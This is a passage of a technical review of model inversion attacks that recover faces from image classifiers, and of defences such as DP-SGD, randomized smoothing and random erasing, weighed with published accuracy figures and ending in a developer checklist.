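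The researchers measured model accuracy on 1,000 CelebA images, one for each person, and the ordinary model classified all of them correctly. They don't say whether these images were in the training set, but they probably were. A classifier needs about 99.7% accuracy on new photographs to have even a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 right, and evaluation classifiers, which researchers build to be as accurate as possible, reach about 95% or 96% on CelebA. If the images came from the training set, then 97.3% and 61.7% measure how well the private models classify photographs they were trained on. Both figures would be lower on new photographs, as would the figures for smoothing.

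On the ordinary model, the attack recovered 73% of the people. Ho and colleagues note that recent attacks report success rates above 90%, and most of the strongest use the model's gradients. An attacker with the parameters would therefore probably recover more than the 44% and 17% measured here. The 17% is the least trustworthy figure, because when Smith and colleagues adapted their attacks, leakage rose most for the defences that had reported the strongest privacy.

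### What the smoothing defence protects

At the same 17% attack accuracy, the model was 95.0% accurate with smoothing and 61.7% accurate with DP-SGD. The researchers call this gap structural, arguing that DP-SGD limits what a model memorises, while the attack exploits how the model's answers change from one query to the next. The attack of Kahla and colleagues is indeed guided by changes in the label. Smoothing makes labels flip less often, which gives the attacker less information.

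Smoothing comes with a theorem, which depends on a radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the noise on each pixel, p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is an upper bound for any other label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Every image within distance R of the submitted one gets the same label, so someone who sees only the label can't tell which of those images the user submitted, except with a small probability that the operator chooses.

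The theorem is about hiding the submitted image from an observer. This has little to do with inversion, because an inversion attacker submits the images and knows what they are. The protected distance R is also tiny, at about 0.12 for σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Spread evenly over the 12,288 numbers of a 64-by-64 colour picture with values between 0 and 1, that is about 0.001 per number, or a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store. The faces that the attack compares surely differ by more. So the drop from 73% to 21% is an experimental result not backed by a guarantee, much like the drop with DP-SGD.

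The result also comes from testing an attack that nobody had adapted to smoothing. An attacker can get around smoothing by inverting a copy of the model, as LOKT does. Against an undefended network, LOKT was much stronger on small images than the attack of Kahla and colleagues. The researchers at 360 AI Security Lab tested copying on a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that smoothing does not prevent it. The copy got worse only as the smoothed model did.

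Smoothing doesn't protect against an attacker who has the parameters, because they can leave out the noise. Keeping it might even help them. Smith and colleagues found that leakage rises closely with adversarial robustness, and smoothing is a way to make a classifier more robust. An attacker who averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, which is close to what AlignMI does, may get a better search direction than the original model gives. Smoothing could help a company that answers queries with only names, provided the attacker doesn't copy the model. A company that ships its model on a phone needs a defence that changes the weights, and of these two defences, only DP-SGD does.

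### Results by privacy budget

The table lists the tests in order of their smallest ε, with ordinary training in brackets. All the budgets are for single records. A dash marks a missing figure.

| ε | Test | Model accuracy | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.98, 4.94, 9.89 | Zhang and colleagues, five digits | — | Generative attack beats the prior-only baseline at every ε |
| 0.5, 1.6, 6 | Zhang's dissertation, ten digits | 91%, 93%, 96% (98.9%) | Pixel search recovers recognisable digits |
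| 1 | Chen, Xiang and colleagues, digits, training on private codes | — | Pixel search recovers nothing recognisable |
| 2, 4, 8 | Lomurno and Matteucci, CIFAR-10 and two other sets | CIFAR-10: 51.8%, 53.8%, 53.6% (66.4%) | Inputs easier to reconstruct from outputs, with 16% to 18% less error |
| 2.7, 4.2, 9.1 | Zhang's dissertation, 153 people | 99%, 99.2%, 99.5% (100%) | Pixel search gets closer to the private photographs than with class-level privacy |
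| 2.9 | *GAMIN*, ten digits | 89% (91%) | People still recognise digits |
| 8 | Park and colleagues, faces | — | Less successful than against ordinary training |
| 3.25 million or more | *Robust Privacy*, 1,000 people | 61.7% (100%) | 17% (73%) |
| 115 million | *Robust Privacy*, 1,000 people | 97.3% (100%) | 44% (73%) |

All the target models trained with ε of 1 or less are digit classifiers. Inversion works against them, except when the classifier was trained on an encoder's codes and the attacker ignored the encoder. These results refute the general claim that a small record-level ε stops inversion. They are weak evidence about face classifiers, which have hundreds of times fewer training images per class.

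The table has two tests on faces with privacy budgets between 1 and 10, the range developers use most often. One found some protection. The other was Zhang's pixel search on 153 people, where the test photographs may not have been truly new. Neither test gives both the attack accuracy and the model's accuracy on new photographs.

The table has no results for ε between 10 and 3.25 million. The guarantee for a single record is weak or meaningless in that range, but a developer might still use DP-SGD there as an ordinary noise-based defence, and would lose less accuracy than at ε = 8. In *Robust Privacy*, attack accuracy fell from 44% to 17% as model accuracy fell from 97.3% to 61.7%, and it is hard to guess from two points whether another setting gives a better trade-off.

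No row in the table includes a white-box generative attack on a private face classifier, at any privacy budget. None clearly has a target model that was pretrained on public images and then fine-tuned with DP-SGD, although developers get accurate private models this way. Bernau and colleagues built such models from a network pretrained on public faces, but ran only membership inference on them. Struppek and colleagues' attack would take about eight hours on one graphics card against the classifier with 100 people.

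## Separating protection from lost accuracy

An attacker can't recover a face from an untrained network, because its weights are random, but the network can't recognise anyone either. DP-SGD also makes a classifier less accurate, so the classifier may leak less partly because it has learned less. Stopping training early is a simpler way to lower accuracy. To credit the noise with protection, a tester has to know how much an equally inaccurate model trained without noise would leak.

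### The predictive-power theorem

Zhang and colleagues proved that better models are easier to invert, in a specific sense of both words. Take a classifier f that gives an image x the probability p_f(y|x) of showing person y. Let p_f(y) be the probability it gives y without an image, which is 0.001 for each of 1,000 equally common people. The predictive power of f for y is

U_f(y) = E[ log p_f(y|x) − log p_f(y) ],

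where the average runs over real photographs of y. If a model gives Anna a probability of 0.9 on every photograph of her, its predictive power for her is log 900, or 6.8. At a probability of 0.5 it is 6.2, and for a model that ignores the image it is 0. The original version also covers attackers who start with a harmless part of the picture, such as the background.

The attacker in the theorem knows p(x), how common each possible face is in the population, and combines it with the model's probabilities by Bayes' rule:

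p_f(x|y) = p_f(y|x) · p(x) / p_f(y).

This gives a distribution over faces, concentrated on those the model classifies as Anna. Zhang and colleagues measure how far it is from the true distribution of Anna's photographs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if the two match. They prove that if model f₁ has at least as much predictive power as model f₂ for every label, then for every label the attacker's distribution is at least as close to the true one with f₁ as with f₂.

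The proof writes the divergence as an average, over Anna's real photographs, of log p(x|y) − log p_f(x|y). It does this for both models and subtracts one from the other. The term log p(x|y) describes Anna, whichever model the attacker has, so it cancels. Bayes' rule then replaces p_f(x|y) and brings in p(x), which cancels too, because the population is the same in both cases. Only the difference in predictive power remains. Applied to a single model, the same steps give an equation:

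D( p(x|y) ‖ p_f(x|y) ) = D( p(x|y) ‖ p(x) ) − U_f(y).

The first term on the right is the distance between Anna's photographs and faces in general, which is everything the attacker has to learn about her. The model supplies U_f(y) of that distance. The training method does not appear in the equation, so against this ideal attacker, DP-SGD protects Anna exactly as much as it lowers the model's predictive power for her. A non-private model with the same predictive power protects her equally well.

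### Where the theorem stops applying

Test accuracy is only a rough measure of predictive power. Suppose two models each classify 80% of Anna's photographs correctly. An overconfident model assigns her a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.0001 when it is wrong, while a cautious model assigns her 0.7 and 0.2. The average log probability is −1.85 for the overconfident model and −0.61 for the cautious one. If both assign her 0.001 without an image, the cautious model has more predictive power and, by the theorem, is easier to invert. DP-SGD tends to produce cautious models, so a private network could leak more to the ideal attacker than an ordinary network with the same accuracy.

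The condition also has to hold for every label, and private training does not lower accuracy evenly across labels. A private model might always recognise 600 of 1,000 people and never the other 400, while a half-trained ordinary model recognises everyone 60% of the time. Both are 60% accurate, but neither has more predictive power for every label, so the theorem does not apply to this pair. The proof works for one label at a time, though, so a tester can still apply it to Anna alone.

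The last difficulty is that the theorem measures the recovery of a distribution, whereas an attack produces a few pictures and succeeds if one of them looks like Anna. Predictive power is an average over her real photographs. The model's scores for all other images affect it only through p_f(y), yet an attacker searches mostly among those images and can end at a decoy. This may be why the network that Smith and colleagues made easy to fool leaked so little at nearly full accuracy. Real attackers fall short of the ideal one by different amounts on different models, and a defence can work by widening that gap, but only until someone finds a better search method.

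Zhang and colleagues tested the trend on ordinary models. They varied the number of training images per class, the use of dropout and the use of batch normalisation, and found that the attack generally did better on models with more predictive power, which they measured by test accuracy. Undefended networks in a later paper show the same trend, but only for a weak attack. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, attacked three classifiers of CelebA faces:

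| Target network | Test accuracy | Attack of Zhang and colleagues | PLG-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 86.9% | 20.1% | 97.5% |
| FaceNet64 | 88.5% | 29.6% | 99.5% |
| IR-152 | 91.2% | 32.4% | 99.5% |

PLG-MI recovers nearly everyone from all three models, so differences in their accuracy can have little effect on its success rate. Losing only a few points of accuracy to privacy training may likewise have little effect on the attack.

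An older result seems to contradict the theorem because it links greater vulnerability to overfitting, which makes a model predict new data worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker in the older result already knows the full joint distribution of images and labels, and so can learn only what is peculiar to the training set. Record-level differential privacy limits that kind of learning. The newer theorem applies to an attacker who does not yet know what Anna looks like and wants to find out.

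### The equal-accuracy control

Theory answers the question only for an ideal attacker, so the tester needs an experiment. The tester trains non-private models that are as inaccurate as the private ones, attacks all of them with equal care, and plots attack accuracy against test accuracy. Early stopping, fewer photographs and a smaller network all lower accuracy, but each also changes something else.

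Early stopping takes the least compute of the ways to match a private model's accuracy without privacy noise. The tester saves a copy of the network every few hundred steps, so a single run supplies models with accuracies from chance to the maximum. A half-trained network also tends to make low-confidence predictions, as private networks do, so it is the closest match to them. It should have the same architecture, normalisation and public pretraining as the private models.

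A network trained on fewer photographs fits them perfectly and is often overconfident. The tester has to remove the photographs permanently. Tran and colleagues left out a new random half of each person's photographs in every pass over the data, but over 100 passes the network still trained on nearly all of them. Its accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training, and attack accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 87.1%.

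A smaller network can turn out to be a defence in its own right. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *CALoR*, squeezed the features of a face classifier through a narrow layer just before the output. These are their results for the IF-GMI attack on FaceScrub:

| Width of the narrow layer | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 98.6% | 77.8% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 48.2% |
| 30 | 97.1% | 13.0% |
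| 15 | 92.3% | 5.0% |

Attack accuracy fell by 30 points between the first two rows, while the model lost almost no accuracy. The narrow layer also used a tanh activation, which Yu and colleagues chose because it shrinks the gradients an attacker follows. A private model would compare very badly with controls like these but might compare well with early-stopped models. Early stopping should supply the main curve, with the other two methods as checks.

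Matching accuracy exactly is impossible, because with 3,000 held-out photographs and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval is about 1.4 points either way. It is easier to choose controls whose accuracy is a few points above and below each private model's and interpolate between them. The tester should also record the average log probability that each model gives the right person, and make a second plot with this measure on the horizontal axis, since it is closer to predictive power than accuracy is. Confidence also affects practical attacks. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers with different average confidence on the private images and found that the less confident ones were harder to invert.

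Suppose an ordinary model is 90% accurate and an attack recovers 80 of 100 people from it. A private model at ε = 8 is 70% accurate, and the attack recovers 30. The attack also recovers 35 people from an early-stopped model with 65% accuracy and 55 from one with 75% accuracy. Linear interpolation between these two gives 45 people for an early-stopped model with 70% accuracy. Private training therefore protected 50 people, 35 through lost accuracy and 15 through something else about the private model. If the attack had recovered 45 people from the private model, the noise would have added no protection beyond the effect of lost accuracy. If it had recovered more than 45, the private model would leak more than its accuracy suggests, as Zhang and colleagues suspected it might.

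A gap of 15 people out of 100 is only convincing if the tester attacks the same people in every model. It also helps to compare only people whom the two models recognise about equally well. The comparison is of little use where the curve is flat because the attack recovers nearly everyone or nearly nobody at both accuracies. Training five early-stopped models three times each adds 15 models to attack, which would take about 190 hours on one graphics card at the earlier estimate of 12.5 hours per model.

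The published face results lack the controls needed to separate protection from lost accuracy. *Robust Privacy* reports attack accuracies of 44% and 17% on private models with 97.3% and 61.7% accuracy, but it includes no non-private model at either level. If the attack also reached 17% on a half-trained, non-private classifier with 61.7% accuracy, the noise would have protected people only by making the model worse, whereas an attack accuracy of 45% on that classifier would show that the noise gave much more protection than the lost accuracy alone.

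Tran and colleagues come closer, though they did not set out to test this. They ran the attack of Struppek and colleagues on ResNet-18 networks trained on FaceScrub, including one trained with differential privacy and several trained on altered images without it. Their tables do not list ε for the private model.

| Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 88.7% |
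| Differential privacy | 89.8% | 75.3% |
| Random cropping | 92.2% | 74.2% |
| CutMix (patches pasted between images) | 98.7% | 67.1% |

The private model leaked as much as the one trained on random crops, and was 2.4 points less accurate. If leakage rises with accuracy, a cropping model trained only to 89.8% accuracy would have leaked less than 74.2%, so the private model leaked at least as much as a cropping model of equal accuracy would. Random cropping may itself be a mild defence, and one network under one attack is weak evidence. But this is the closest comparison to an equal-accuracy control in the literature on private face classifiers, and it shows no protection beyond what the lost accuracy would explain.

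### Mutual information against DP-SGD

Another kind of comparison sets DP-SGD against a rival defence at the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues did this for their own method, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · I(X; Ŷ).

The mutual information I(X; Ŷ) measures how much a model's output Ŷ reveals about its input X. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so the defence makes one layer random and penalises the information that passes through it. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, hides more about the input but lowers accuracy more.

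They trained a VGG16 network on CelebA faces with each defence, tuning the settings until the two models had similar accuracy, 81.4% with DP-SGD and 80.8% with the penalty. They then ran Zhang and colleagues' attack on both. The reconstructions from the DP-SGD model kept many features of the right person, while those from the penalised model looked like someone else. They judged these examples by eye, but their plots of attack accuracy against model accuracy also show a wide advantage for the penalty.

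The comparison shows that DP-SGD was the worse of two defences, but it includes no non-private model with 81% accuracy, so it does not show whether DP-SGD gave any protection. Wang and colleagues give no ε for the 81.4% model. Undefended networks of the same type reach 86% to 87% in other papers, so the model lost only about five points. For a face classifier, such a small loss suggests very little noise and a very large ε. In Wang and colleagues' warfarin test, more accurate models were easier to invert, and this trend held for every attack they tried.

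Later tests have not confirmed the ranking. Tran and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 65.5% on the penalised ResNet-18 and 75.3% on the private one. On ResNet-101 the order reversed, with 82.1% for the penalised model and 74.9% for the private one. The penalised model's own accuracy was about 1.3 points higher in both cases.

### Three other defences and their costs

Bilateral dependency optimisation came from an attempt to repair the mutual information penalty, which works against the classifier's own goal of making outputs depend on inputs. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, apply one penalty and one reward to every hidden layer Z of the network:

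loss = prediction error + λ₁ · Σ d(X, Z) − λ₂ · Σ d(Z, Y).

Here d is a statistical measure of dependence. Training penalizes layers for keeping details of the image X and rewards them for keeping whatever predicts the label Y. Peng and colleagues trained VGG16 on CelebA at three strengths and ran Chen and colleagues' attack on it. The attack recovered 75.9% from an undefended model with 86.2% accuracy.

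| Strength | Mutual information: test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Bilateral: test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 78.7% | 69.6% | 80.4% | 46.5% |
| Medium | 68.4% | 54.7% | 70.3% | 31.0% |
| Strong | 53.9% | 32.7% | 53.5% | 16.9% |

Two models with about 54% accuracy had attack accuracies of 33% and 17%, so model accuracy alone does not determine how much this attack recovers. Even the mildest bilateral setting lowered model accuracy by about six percentage points.

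As a defence, transfer learning means training the network on public images and then updating only its later layers on the private photographs, so the early layers never receive any private information. In tests by Tran and colleagues, this reduced the model's accuracy by between 3 and 5.5 points.

Negative label smoothing changes the target scores used in training. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. With a smoothing factor of −0.05, the target is about 1.05 for the right label and slightly below zero for the rest, which pushes the network toward extremely confident predictions. The loss in accuracy ranged from 0.1 points on ResNet-101 to 6.6 on a related design, ResNeSt-101.

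The next table gives Tran and colleagues' results for ResNet-101 on FaceScrub under Struppek and colleagues' attack. Tran and colleagues' own defence, random erasing, blanks out a random square of each photograph every time the network trains on it.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 83.0% |
| Differential privacy | 91.4% | 74.9% |
| Mutual information penalty | 92.7% | 82.1% |
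| Bilateral dependency | 90.3% | 67.1% |
| Transfer learning | 90.1% | 31.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 94.8% | 33.1% |
| Random erasing, up to 80% of the image | 95.2% | 15.5% |

By these figures, differential privacy is a poor choice, but the figures overstate the protection given by the defences at the bottom. Negative label smoothing and transfer learning both leaked far more after Smith and colleagues retuned the attack, and Ho and colleagues traced most of transfer learning's apparent protection to the evaluation classifier. Tran and colleagues asked people to compare reconstructions from their own model with those from the transfer-learning model, and people picked the two almost equally often, 509 and 537 times in 1,590 votes.

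Newer attacks and better-trained targets also shrink the gains, even without retuning. Yu and colleagues adjusted each defence until the ResNet-152 models had nearly the same accuracy on FaceScrub, then ran the IF-GMI attack. They tested networks pretrained on ImageNet, as in most earlier studies, and networks pretrained on a large public collection of faces.

| Defence | ImageNet: test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Faces: test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
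|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 85.8% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Mutual information penalty | 88.2% | 81.2% | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| Bilateral dependency | 88.6% | 79.2% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| Transfer learning | 88.4% | 64.6% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Negative label smoothing | 88.8% | 29.6% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

With face pretraining, none of the four earlier defences stopped the attack. A company that builds a face classifier would pretrain on faces, so the right half of the table is the more realistic one. Yu and colleagues' defence, the narrow layer plus a loss that lowers confidence, held IF-GMI to 60.8% attack accuracy at 96.8% classifier accuracy. Part of this protection may also fail against an adapted attack, because some of it comes from a tanh activation that would not hinder an attacker who does not use gradients. Adding tanh to the layer, with its width unchanged, cut attack accuracy from 82.0%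 to 64.8% and changed classifier accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

None of these defences carries a formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues write that their penalty improves the trade-off but does not prevent the attack. DP-SGD does have a guarantee, though for single records, and a developer can keep it while adding some of the other defences. Random erasing and negative label smoothing act on each photograph separately, so DP-SGD can still clip each photograph's gradient. Transfer learning leaves fewer weights to add noise to. Bilateral dependency optimisation breaks the guarantee, as batch normalisation does, because its dependence measures compare all the images in a batch.

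### Noise on the answers

A developer who has already trained a model may prefer to randomise its outputs rather than change the model. Ye and colleagues' method randomises the confidence scores. For a model with two labels and scores of 0.2 and 0.8, it splits the range from 0 to 1 at 0.5. It replaces the low score with 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 and the high score with a value from 0.5 to 0.9, favouring values near the original. It then rescales the pair to add up to 1, giving perhaps 0.3 and 0.7. The order of the scores never changes, so the predicted label and the model's accuracy stay the same.

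They tested it against a network trained to reconstruct the submitted image from the scores, the same kind of attack that Lomurno and Matteucci ran. The table gives the pixel error of the reconstructions (higher is less accurate) and the accuracy of a membership inference attack on MNIST (50% is random guessing).

| ε per score | Error, MNIST | Error, Fashion-MNIST | Error, CIFAR-10 | Membership inference, MNIST |
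|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.935 | 0.708 | 0.392 | 70.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.928 | 0.697 | 0.502 | 52.0% |
| 1.4 | 0.927 | 0.695 | 0.429 | 51.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.925 | 0.694 | 0.428 | 50.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.924 | 0.691 | 0.426 | 49.8% |

The noise stopped membership inference. On two of the three datasets it slightly lowered the pixel error, which would normally mean better reconstructions. On CIFAR-10 the error rose, but it rose most at ε = 2, the setting with the least noise. Ye and colleagues argue that pixel error is a poor measure of reconstruction quality, and they show images that get blurrier as ε falls. They don't report attack accuracy, so they have no number to support the claim that the method defends against inversion.

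The ε here applies to each score, so an ε of 0.1 adds up to 1 for one answer with ten labels, and would add up to 100 with 1,000 people as the labels. The guarantee covers the exact scores for a submitted picture. It could not be extended to training records, because if removing one of Anna's photographs changes the top label for some image, a method that always returns the true top label reveals the change with certainty.

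An attacker can also avoid the noise with a label-only attack, which uses only the predicted name, and the method preserves that name. In tests by Tran and colleagues, the label-only attack of Kahla and colleagues recovered 57.4% of people from an undefended VGG16. Ye and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They tried to train the inversion network on noisy scores and report that the training "did not converge". That is weak evidence of safety, since a network that ignored the scores and always drew the average picture would converge. As with smoothing, an attacker who holds the model can leave out the noise.

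Noise that can change the label does give a guarantee about training records. In PATE, a method that Ye and colleagues describe, the developer trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data, adds noise to the count of their votes, and uses the noisy votes to label public images. The developer then trains a "student" model on the labelled images and can publish it. PATE works better when each class has many images. If 30 teachers share Anna's 30 photographs, each learns her face from one picture, but with fewer teachers the noise outweighs the votes. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, so a student that recognises Anna may be open to inversion like any other model.

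### Choosing a defence

The choice depends on what is secret, who will hold the model and how accurate it has to be. A developer can consider these in that order.

1. **Decide whether the secret belongs to a record or to a label.** In a chest X-ray classifier, a label such as "pneumonia" covers thousands of patients, and a typical picture of pneumonia harms none of them. The danger is that the model exposes one patient's scan or reveals that the patient was in the data. Record-level DP-SGD is made for this, and none of the defences in the last table offers a guarantee in its place. If patients have several scans each, the developer should clip per patient. In a face classifier the label itself is the secret, and the record-level guarantee does not cover it.

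2. **Set the lowest acceptable accuracy before running any attack.** Train the private models with public pretraining and discard those that fall short. If the only survivors have an ε in the thousands or millions, DP-SGD is one empirical defence among others and has to earn its place by test results.

3. **Attack the survivors and the early-stopped controls,** retuning the attack for each and scoring with two evaluation classifiers. If the private models fall clearly below the control curve under both, the noise is protecting people, and DP-SGD is worth its cost against inversion. If they fall on the curve, the developer could get the same protection by training for less time. Then the only reason to pay for DP-SGD is the guarantee for single records, which may still be reason enough.

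4. **If too many people remain exposed, try another defence at the same accuracy.** Random erasing and a narrow final layer are the cheapest to test, and the developer can combine either with DP-SGD. The test needs a label-only attack and a gradient attack with a changed loss, because several defences work mainly by spoiling gradients. For 1,000 customers, an attack accuracy of 17% means that about 170 have a recoverable face, and the developer has to decide whether that is tolerable before seeing which defence wins.

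5. **If nothing gets the number low enough, keep the model on a server.** The server should return only names, and only to users it can identify. The label-only attack of Kahla and colleagues needs 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, so a limit of 100 queries a day would stretch it to between 100 and 160 days for each face. An attacker with many accounts would be faster, so the operator also has to watch for accounts that submit streams of similar faces. A phone app that must work offline cannot use this option. Its developer could ship a network that only compares two faces and store each user's reference data on that user's own phone, so that no single file contains a label for every customer.
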